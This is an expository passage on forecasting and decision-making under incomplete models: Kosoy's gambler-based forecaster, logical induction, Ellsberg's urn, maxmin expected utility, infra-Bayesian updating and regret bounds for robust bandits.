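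In the second step, we give each gambler a weight and add their bets together. There is always a forecast that gives all its probability to the sequences on which the combined payoff is highest. At this forecast, the price of the combined payoff equals the most it can pay, so the gamblers can't make a joint profit on any sequence. Kosoy uses the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem to prove that this forecast exists. The theorem guarantees a fixed point for certain maps that send each point to a convex set of points.

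The third step shows that no single gambler can win an unlimited amount. Together the gamblers never gain, so one of them can win only what the others lose, and their losses are limited. To limit these losses, Kosoy replaces each gambler with copies that have budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a copy never loses more than its budget. Each gambler needs many copies because nobody knows in advance how much he will lose before his bets pay off. The copy with budget b has a weight of 1/b³, and the gamblers have weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

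With these weights, the losses total at most π⁴/36, or about 2.7. A gambler of weight w, counting all his copies, can therefore never be more than 2.7/w ahead. For the tenth gambler on the list, this limit is about 271.

For example, suppose two gamblers have equal weight, and ignore their tolerances. One acts on the model that mismatches have a probability of at most 0.1, and sells p − 0.1 tickets if the forecast p is above 0.1. The other acts on the model that the probability is at least 0.2, and buys 0.2 − p tickets if p is below 0.2. Their bets cancel at p = 0.15, where each trades 0.05 of a ticket.

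Suppose the true rate is 0.05. The buyer then loses 0.005 per pair on average, and the seller gains the same amount. After about 200 pairs, the buyer's copy with budget 1 is bankrupt. The buyer's remaining copies have a total weight of about 0.2, against 1.2 for the seller's copies, and the forecast falls to about 0.114. After another 180 pairs, the copy with budget 2 is also bankrupt and the forecast is about 0.106. It continues to fall towards 0.1, but not to the true rate of 0.05, because neither gambler sells below 0.1. The theorem guarantees only that the forecast converges to the true model.

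The fourth step brings in probability. If a model is true, the expected gain of its gambler in each round is at least ε/2 times the size of his bet. Kosoy uses the theory of martingales to show that two things then happen with probability 1:

- The gambler's total losses stay limited.
- If the sizes of his bets add up to infinity, so do his gains.

The third step rules out infinite gains, so the sizes of his bets have a finite sum and therefore shrink to 0. They can shrink to 0 only if the forecast's distance from the model falls to ε or nearly ε. This holds for every tolerance ε on the list, so the distance converges to 0.

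Bets about the distant future can remain unsettled for a long time, so the gambler places a new bet only when the outstanding ones can change his total by at most 1. Kosoy shows that if the gambler's bets have a finite sum, he will eventually be free to bet in every round, so he cannot miss an error by waiting.

### Who bets against whom

Shafer and Vovk test the paired-bits hypothesis by letting Skeptic buy mismatch tickets at 0.1, the price the hypothesis sets. In Kosoy's construction, someone who accepts the hypothesis sells these tickets whenever a complete forecast prices them above 0.1. In both cases a large profit is evidence against whatever set the price, which is the partial hypothesis for Shafer and Vovk and the complete forecast for Kosoy.

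| | Testing a partial forecast | Defensive forecasting | Incomplete models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Forecaster announce? | Prices for some payoffs | A probability, or a list of prices, for each round | A probability measure for the whole future |
| Who bets? | Skeptic, after seeing the prices | Skeptic, who reveals beforehand how he will bet at each price | Gamblers for each partial hypothesis, who also reveal their bets beforehand |
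| What is the guarantee? | The upper probability that Skeptic's capital ever reaches C times its initial value is at most 1/C | Skeptic's capital never rises, whatever Reality does | With probability 1, the forecasts converge to every true model on the list |
| What does the guarantee assume? | Skeptic never risks bankruptcy | Bets change continuously with the forecast | The list is countable, and the true process belongs to at least one of its models |

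The reversal changes what we learn about a hypothesis. Skeptic's capital measures the evidence against it, whereas Kosoy's forecaster never classifies a model as false. The gamblers for a false model may lose their money, but they may also stop betting because the forecasts happen to agree with the model.

As with K29, one can't tell from the announced probabilities which are reliable, so the probability of the next first bit looks as reliable as that of the next mismatch. But a complete measure is easy to use in decisions. Kosoy's earlier post *towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction* proposed maximising expected utility under such a measure, which would come from an "inner prediction market". Kosoy's later decision theory, infra-Bayesianism, works with the sets themselves.

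### Three versions of the same fixed point

For a single bit, the fixed point in the proof is the safe forecast from defensive forecasting. A forecast that gives all its probability to Skeptic's best outcomes must be 1 if he wants to buy tickets at that price and 0 if he wants to sell, and it can lie in between only if he doesn't bet. These are the three cases in the proof by Vovk and colleagues.

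Kosoy points out that their forecast is only one probability for the next bit. However, Akimichi Takemura had already extended the result in 2004, according to *Predictions as statements and decisions*. In his version, the outcome can be any point of a compact metric space, and Forecaster announces a whole probability measure on that space. The infinite sequences of bits form such a space, so Takemura's lemma covers a single bet on the entire future. Kosoy's construction also handles overlapping bets from different rounds and adds the gamblers who act on incomplete models.

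Kosoy took the method from work on uncertainty about logical statements. Someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic may still be unsure whether a particular 200-digit number is prime, because working it out takes time. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) treat probabilities for such statements as share prices. They define a logical inductor as a computable reasoning process whose prices no polynomial-time trading strategy can exploit. They prove that a logical inductor exists for every process that gradually produces theorems.

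*Logical Induction* (2016), a longer paper on the method, explains how the prices are set. The proof uses a map that raises the price of a statement if the trader would buy it and lowers the price if he would sell it. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map leaves some list of prices unchanged, and at those prices the trader buys only statements priced at $1 and sells only statements priced at $0. The earlier proof for linear protocols uses the same idea, adding Skeptic's purchases to the price list. The logical inductor finds approximately correct prices by brute-force search, so the trader may still gain a very small amount each day.

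Kosoy adapted this method to forecast observations instead of logical statements. The observations can be random, and each forecast is a probability measure on a space that may be infinite. A logical inductor has to withstand every trader with an efficient strategy, but for Kosoy's theorem the forecaster only has to withstand the gamblers for the models on the list.

### How long convergence takes

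The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The limit on each gambler's winnings restricts how much a forecaster can lose to him in total, but not when she loses it. If two models make the same predictions about the first million pairs, no forecaster can tell them apart until after those pairs. The order of the list also matters, because the first gamblers on it have the largest weights and the later ones join only as the game goes on. For two complete forecasters, Vovk's *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) gives results that hold for each individual sequence and after finitely many rounds.

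More is known about how a different forecaster, Solomonoff induction, handles the copied bits. This method from the 1960s predicts a sequence by combining all computable explanations, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Its usual guarantee requires the process to be computable, so it doesn't apply if the first bits are arbitrary. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, shows that the original method can fail to learn patterns like this copying, while a version with normalised probabilities learns every computable one.

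Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, examine how fast the errors shrink. If the whole sequence is computable and has a description of k bits, the errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. If only some of the bits follow a computable pattern, the sum of the errors on those bits can be infinite. The sum of their squares is still finite, as with errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but the bound on that sum grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern.

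Kosoy's later paper *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) gives exact limits on mistakes in a simpler setting without probabilities. A hypothesis lists the outcomes that are possible in each situation. For example, it might use physics to limit where a car can be a moment from now, but leave open what the driver will do. The forecaster also announces a set of outcomes, and her forecast is correct if it contains what happens and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. She can no longer always pass by announcing every outcome, because that is a mistake whenever the true hypothesis is more specific.

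Kosoy proves that, depending on the list of hypotheses, the number of mistakes the best forecaster may have to make in N rounds either stays below a constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or grows in proportion to N.

With finitely many hypotheses, the smallest number of mistakes a forecaster can guarantee is at most one less than the number of hypotheses, and it can be that high. Suppose that one of 1,000 lamps is always on, and the others may be on or off. There are 1,000 hypotheses, one for each lamp that could be the special one. In each round the forecaster hears which lamp comes next and has to say which states are possible. If she says "on or off" about the special lamp, she is wrong but will never see evidence of it. Her best strategy is to say "on" about each lamp until she has seen it off, which may lead to 999 mistakes. When each hypothesis and each forecast names a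 single outcome, a forecaster with 1,000 hypotheses can avoid making more than 9 mistakes.

### Countable lists and the cost of computing

Kosoy's theorem covers only countable lists of incomplete models. For one unknown rate, we can list the intervals with rational endpoints, but we have to choose such a list for each new kind of hypothesis. If the true model isn't on the list, the theorem gives no guarantee unless a listed model contains it.

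The forecaster may also be very hard to compute. The proof shows that a suitable forecast exists after every history but gives no practical method for finding it. In the informal note *on the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, Kosoy compares this with Bayesian inference, which is efficient for a modest number of hypotheses if each one's probability for the next observation is easy to compute. Even with a modest number of simple gamblers, the forecaster has to find a fixed point, which is often as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient general method.

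The note proposes a class of "convex gamblers" who would make this easier. Each has a convex function g that measures how bad he considers a forecast, and he always bets in the direction in which g falls fastest. For the seller in the earlier example, g is ½(p − 0.1)² if p is above 0.1, and 0 otherwise. Above 0.1, the slope of g is p − 0.1, which is the number of tickets he sells. For the buyer, g is ½(0.2 − p)² if p is below 0.2, and 0 otherwise.

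The sum of convex functions is convex, so the combined bet of any number of such gamblers also comes from a convex function. At that function's minimum, moving the forecast towards any possible outcome can't make the function smaller, so the combined bet can't gain from that outcome. In the example, the minimum is at p = 0.15, where the two bets cancelled. The forecaster can therefore replace the search for a fixed point with convex optimisation, for which efficient methods exist.

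Kosoy expects that this class probably includes suitable gamblers for incomplete models, with g as a convex function of the distance between the forecast and the model. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance has kinks where it has no unique slope, and Kosoy suggests smoothing it or letting the gambler choose among several bets at those points, but doesn't work this out in the note. The budgets in the proof can also shrink a bet by a factor that depends on the forecast, so the smaller bet may no longer come from a convex function. The note doesn't address this either. The optimisation can also be very large, since a forecast of the next 20 bits consists of more than a million probabilities.

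## Is what a partial forecast leaves open Knightian uncertainty, and how should one act on it?

In the paired-bits game, the event that the next first bit is 1 has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1. There are three ways to read this gap:

- For Walley, the forecaster will neither buy nor sell a ticket on the bit at any price between 0 and 1.
- For Shafer and Vovk, the forecast makes no prediction about the bit, so neither value can count against it.
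- For Knight, nobody has a probability for the bit, because none exists or because nobody can find it out.

### Why there is a gap

A forecast can leave open a probability that somebody knows. Suppose the people using the telegraph line toss a fair coin to choose each first bit. The forecast still offers Skeptic no bet on that bit, but anyone who has watched them do this knows that each value has probability 1/2.

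A person can also refuse to bet on an event whose probability she knows. If someone tosses a fair coin, looks at it and then offers to bet with her, he will bet only when he is going to win, so she does well to refuse at every price between 0 and 1.

Conversely, someone who knows no probability may still name a single price, such as 0.5 for each first bit, and then there is no gap.

The gaps in a forecast are sure to become gaps in a person's own prices only if she bets on the strength of the forecast alone. Whether they are also Knightian depends on why Forecaster left the prices out, and we can't learn that from the prices. The sequences described earlier that are random only for an interval are one mixed case, because each pair has an exact mismatch rate that no computer program can work out.

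### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow. A person can choose between tickets, each of which pays $100 if a single marble drawn from the urn is one of the ticket's colours.

| The ticket pays on | Lower probability | Upper probability | Worst-case expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| Blue | 0 | 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | $33.33 |
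| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | $66.67 |

People usually prefer the ticket on red to the ticket on blue, and "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both choices if people pick the ticket they think is more likely to win. The first choice implies that P(red) > P(blue). The second implies that P(blue) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore that P(blue) > P(red).

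The usual choices violate Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which is part of the standard argument for using a single probability. Under this principle, a payoff that both options share should not affect the choice between them. The second pair of tickets differs from the first only in that both tickets also pay $100 on yellow.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, works through another of Ellsberg's examples. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People value a $100 bet on red the same as one on black in each urn, but they value both bets less in the unknown urn. If they assigned a single probability to red in each urn, the values of the two bets on that urn would add up to $100, so at least one bet on the unknown urn would be worth $50 or more. If they instead let the probability of red in the unknown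 urn range from 0.4 to 0.6 and value each bet at its lowest expected payoff, each bet on that urn is worth $40 and each bet on the known urn is worth $50.

### Choosing by the worst case

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave axioms for this way of choosing. A person has a closed convex set C of probability measures and a utility function u. The value of an act f, such as buying a ticket, is

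the smallest expected value of u(f) under any measure in C,

and she takes the act with the highest value. If C contains every distribution that fits Ellsberg's first urn, the last column of the table gives these values, and they lead to the usual choices. They are also the lower prices of the tickets, so the rule amounts to choosing the act with the highest lower price.

Two axioms distinguish the theory from ordinary expected utility:

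- Uncertainty aversion: someone who is indifferent between two acts never considers a coin toss between them worse than either. A ticket on blue and a ticket on yellow are each worth $0 in the worst case. Tossing a fair coin to decide which to take is worth $33.33, because the two probabilities always add up to 2/3.
- Certainty independence: mixing two acts with the same constant payoff does not change which one she prefers. Mixing them with an uncertain payoff may. She prefers the red ticket to the blue one. But a coin toss between red and yellow is worth only $16.67, against $33.33 for one between blue and yellow.

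Gilboa and Schmeidler show that a person's preferences determine C uniquely, except in a degenerate case. So C describes how she chooses, and it need not contain every distribution that fits the evidence. Someone whose C gives blue probabilities from 0.2 to 0.4 also makes the usual choices, but she is far less cautious than someone whose C covers the full range from 0 to 2/3. The second person would rather have $1 on red than $100 on blue.

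Game-theoretic probability has no such decision rule. If a person can trade at Forecaster's prices, the lower price of a payoff is the amount of certain money she can turn it into. But these prices are often hypothetical, and then she needs a decision rule from outside the theory.

Walley's criterion adds less to the forecast than Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. It requires her to prefer one act to another only if the first act's payoff minus the second's has a positive lower prevision. For the tickets on red and blue, the expected difference ranges from −$33.33 to $33.33, so she may choose either, as she may with the other pair. The worst-case rule always ranks the acts, but it does so by adding to the forecast an attitude toward the gap.

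The worst-case rule can be very cautious. Suppose a person can pay $1 for a bet that returns $1,000 if the next first bit is 1. In the worst case she loses her dollar, so she refuses. She also refuses the same bet on 0. But if she can take both bets at once, she gains $998 for certain, so she accepts. Under this rule, whether a bet is worth taking depends on which other bets are available.

### When new information reverses a plan

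Suppose she chooses the ticket on "blue or yellow" and then learns that the marble is not yellow. If there are b blue marbles, the probability of red is now 30/(30 + b), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, so the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. Her ticket now pays only on blue and has a worst-case value of $0. The ticket on "red or yellow" now pays only on red and has a worst-case value of $33.33, so she wants to switch. If she learns instead that the marble is yellow, both tickets pay $100 and she loses nothing by switching.

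She can foresee that if she hears the news, she will end up with a ticket that is now worth $33.33 to her, and that if she doesn't, she can keep one worth $66.67. So she would pay up to $33.33 not to be told.

*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) takes dynamic consistency, which rules out such reversals, as a central axiom. It derives from this axiom that the person must update every measure in her set by Bayes's rule and that the set must be "rectangular". Rectangularity is the pasting condition from an earlier section, which lets us follow one measure at first and switch to another later.

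The distributions that fit Ellsberg's urn do not form a rectangular set for this news. More yellow marbles mean fewer blue ones, so the probability of yellow constrains the probability of red given that the marble is not yellow. To make the set rectangular, we combine every probability of yellow from 0 to 2/3 with every probability of red, given that the marble is not yellow, from 1/3 to 1. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe this step as adding experts to a group until the group's opinions form the smallest rectangular set that contains the original opinions.

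The larger set contains a distribution in which the marble is certainly red. The worst-case value of "blue or yellow" therefore drops to $0, while "red or yellow" is still worth $33.33. She now takes "red or yellow" at the start and keeps it whatever she hears. But she has made her choices consistent by ignoring her knowledge that exactly 30 of the 90 marbles are red.

The paired-bits forecast doesn't have this problem, because sets that come from round-by-round prices are already rectangular. But the engineer who believes the mismatch rate is constant would have to add all the measures under which it varies, and could then no longer learn the rate from past pairs.

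Dynamic consistency also limits which attitudes to uncertainty are possible. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, study people who value a plan for consumption over time by working backwards. Under a standard monotonicity assumption, these people's aversion to ambiguity must be constant, so raising their utility by the same amount in every case would not make them more or less cautious.

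### Remembering what would have happened

Kosoy and Alexander Appel keep the original set but change how it is updated in infra-Bayesianism, a theory they began publishing in 2020. Appel, writing as Diffractor in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, explains that it grew out of an interest in Kosoy's posts on incomplete models. It is meant for agents, including AI systems, whose hypotheses do not include an exact description of the world. It uses the worst-case rule, but replaces ordinary probability measures with what *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) calls a-measures. Each a-measure pairs a measure, whose total may be less than 1, with a number called the offset.

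When an observation comes in, the measure keeps only the outcomes that are still possible, without scaling their probabilities back up to 1. The offset records what the plan would have earned, on average, in the cases that the observation has ruled out. For the urn with b blue marbles, the offset after "not yellow" is (60 − b)/90 times $100, the expected payment on yellow. In units of $100, her two options are then worth

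keep the blue ticket: b/90 + (60 − b)/90 = 2/3,

switch to the red ticket: 30/90 + (60 − b)/90 = (90 − b)/90.

The value of switching falls to 1/3 if all 60 marbles are blue, so she keeps her ticket, as she had planned. The show notes for the podcast episode *Infrabayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* point to an earlier paper, *Updating ambiguous beliefs*, for this update rule.

The disadvantage is that her choice depends on what would have happened if the marble had been yellow. Suppose her original ticket had paid only on blue. After the same news, keeping it would be worth b/90, which may be 0, and switching to red would be worth 1/3, so she would switch. In both cases she chooses between a ticket on red and a ticket on blue, knowing the same facts about the urn. Appel regards this kind of behaviour as an advantage because it leads naturally to an implementation of updateless decision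 theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything.

### What a learner can guarantee

The worst-case rule needs a set of measures, and a learner may not know which set is right. Kosoy's 2024 thesis treats this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action, called an arm, and sees only that action's result. Each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to every arm. In each round, Reality may pick any distribution from the true set for the chosen arm, and her choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

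In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights every day. People in one neighbourhood drive to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown, while the split may change from day to day and may even depend on the lights. The city wants to keep the total waiting time short. If drivers to the beach wait longer on average than drivers to the cinema, the worst case is that everybody goes to the beach, so the city should make the average waits equal. To decide how long the waits should be, it has to learn the expected number of trips, but not how people choose.

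Kosoy measures success by regret:

regret after N rounds = N × (best worst-case expected reward under the true hypothesis) − (total expected reward).

K29's guarantee, by contrast, compares a person's losses with those of the best fixed action in hindsight. The worst-case benchmark is less demanding, but a person can still meet it when Reality's responses to the arms follow no regular pattern.

Kosoy's guarantee requires four assumptions:

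1. Each set restricts only the average outcome.
2. The restrictions are linear equations, such as "the expected number of trips is 0.6". Inequalities are not allowed.
3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply with it.
4. A fixed, finite number of parameters describes all the hypotheses, and the equations are linear in these parameters.

Under these assumptions, the regret grows like √N, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring these factors and the constants, it is about 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. The constants can be large, because the bound grows with the square of the number of parameters and increases when the equations only just touch the range of possible outcomes. If the hypotheses are distinct enough, regret grows only logarithmically.

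The second assumption excludes hypotheses like "the probability of a mismatch is at most r", where r is unknown. Kosoy reports that simple examples with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds.

The algorithm assumes that the most favorable hypothesis it hasn't ruled out is true, and that Reality will do the worst that hypothesis allows. Suppose arm A has a worst-case reward of 0.6 under one hypothesis and 0.3 under another, and arm B has 0.5 under both. The algorithm tries A first. As long as A's rewards average at least 0.6, it doesn't matter that only 0.3 may be guaranteed. If they average less, that is evidence for the second hypothesis, and the algorithm eventually switches to B.

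*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends this to a much wider class of problems and finds a condition that largely determines whether a learner can keep regret below N^a for some a < 1. Its algorithm estimates the result of each arm with a prediction market that works like Kosoy's forecaster. The market has a bettor for each hypothesis, and the estimates are set so that no bettor can profit forever.

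With 1,000 hypotheses, the squared errors relative to a true hypothesis add up to at most about 12.2 over all rounds, with probability at least 0.99. Each error is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how different two distributions are, between the estimate and the nearest distribution in that hypothesis's set.

But accurate estimates can be too optimistic. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for some arm. The arm always gives 0.8, but the market keeps predicting 0.9. This prediction fits the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor never profits from the overestimate. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. With this bettor in the market, the total overestimate over 10,000 rounds is at most about 470, again with probability at least 0.99.

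For the linear problems in Kosoy's thesis, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound that grows linearly with the number of parameters instead of quadratically. They also cover problems in which each action changes the state of the environment. Their regret bound for these problems grows like √T, where T is the number of attempts at the task, while the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). But their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

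*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for the special case where the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. The algorithm's regret again grows like √T up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can achieve slower growth.

Their learner uses an ellipsoid to record which average outcomes it has seen for which arms. It plays the arm with the best worst-case reward among the outcomes that fit this record. If the results lie clearly outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include them, which can happen only a small number of times. The learner may never discover everything Reality could do, but it doesn't need to protect itself against moves Reality never makes.

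In a simpler version, the learner plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds before checking the results, and the regret grows like T^(2/3). The improvement to √T comes from checking after every round and stopping early if the results are bad enough. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve many problems for which nobody knows one. For example, if the ball of outcomes is replaced by a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of results, finding the best arm is hard even if the learner knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak construct another example in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

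### Should every gap be filled?

Many Bayesians would give each colour in Ellsberg's urn a probability of 1/3, because nothing favours blue over yellow. The tickets on red and blue are then worth the same, and so are the other two. After the news that the marble is not yellow, red and blue each have a probability of 1/2, so there is no reason to change tickets. In general, someone with a single probability measure has no reason to pay to avoid free information, because she expects to do at least as well by using it as by ignoring it.

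A Bayesian can distinguish the known 30 red marbles from the guess about the blue ones, despite the objection that this approach treats them alike. One way is to give every number of blue marbles from 0 to 60 the same probability. If ten draws with replacement then produce no blue marble, the probability of blue falls from 1/3 to about 0.08, while the probability of red stays at 1/3.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that treating the usual choices as rational has consequences most economists would find absurd. A person may avoid information, as in the urn example, or let irrelevant sunk costs influence her. The infra-Bayesian update similarly makes a choice depend on payments that can no longer happen. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that the "beliefs" in theories of ambiguity aversion lack a useful notion of updating.

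Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the usual choices come from a habit that people carry over to experiments where nobody is manipulating the odds. Outside the laboratory, the habit is sensible, because the person who offers a bet can often influence the odds, so it is wise to avoid bets with unknown odds.

*Economics and Philosophy* published the criticism in a 2009 special issue with several replies, including *Is it Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* by Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees that theories of ambiguity aversion had not shown the usual choices to be rational. He thinks people should aim for robust choices, meaning ones that hold up under many possible probabilities, instead of avoiding ambiguity as such. On this view, a choice can legitimately depend on what else is on offer, so it need not be irrational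 to refuse each of the two $1 bets on the first bit when it is offered alone but accept them together.

In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that the Bayesian method does not answer basic questions such as what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. Symmetry suggests an answer for the urn but not for the first bits of the pairs, which may follow any pattern. For those bits, a Bayesian would have to spread probability over all the ways people might choose what to send.

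The argument for the worst-case rule is strongest if Reality can respond to what we do. Drivers may change their route when the lights change, and a rival who sees our bets may choose the first bits to make us lose. A single probability for the gap can then be wrong because we acted on it. The marbles, however, were in the urn before anyone chose a ticket. If nobody filled the urn to beat us, assuming the worst gives up expected money to guard against an opponent who doesn't exist.
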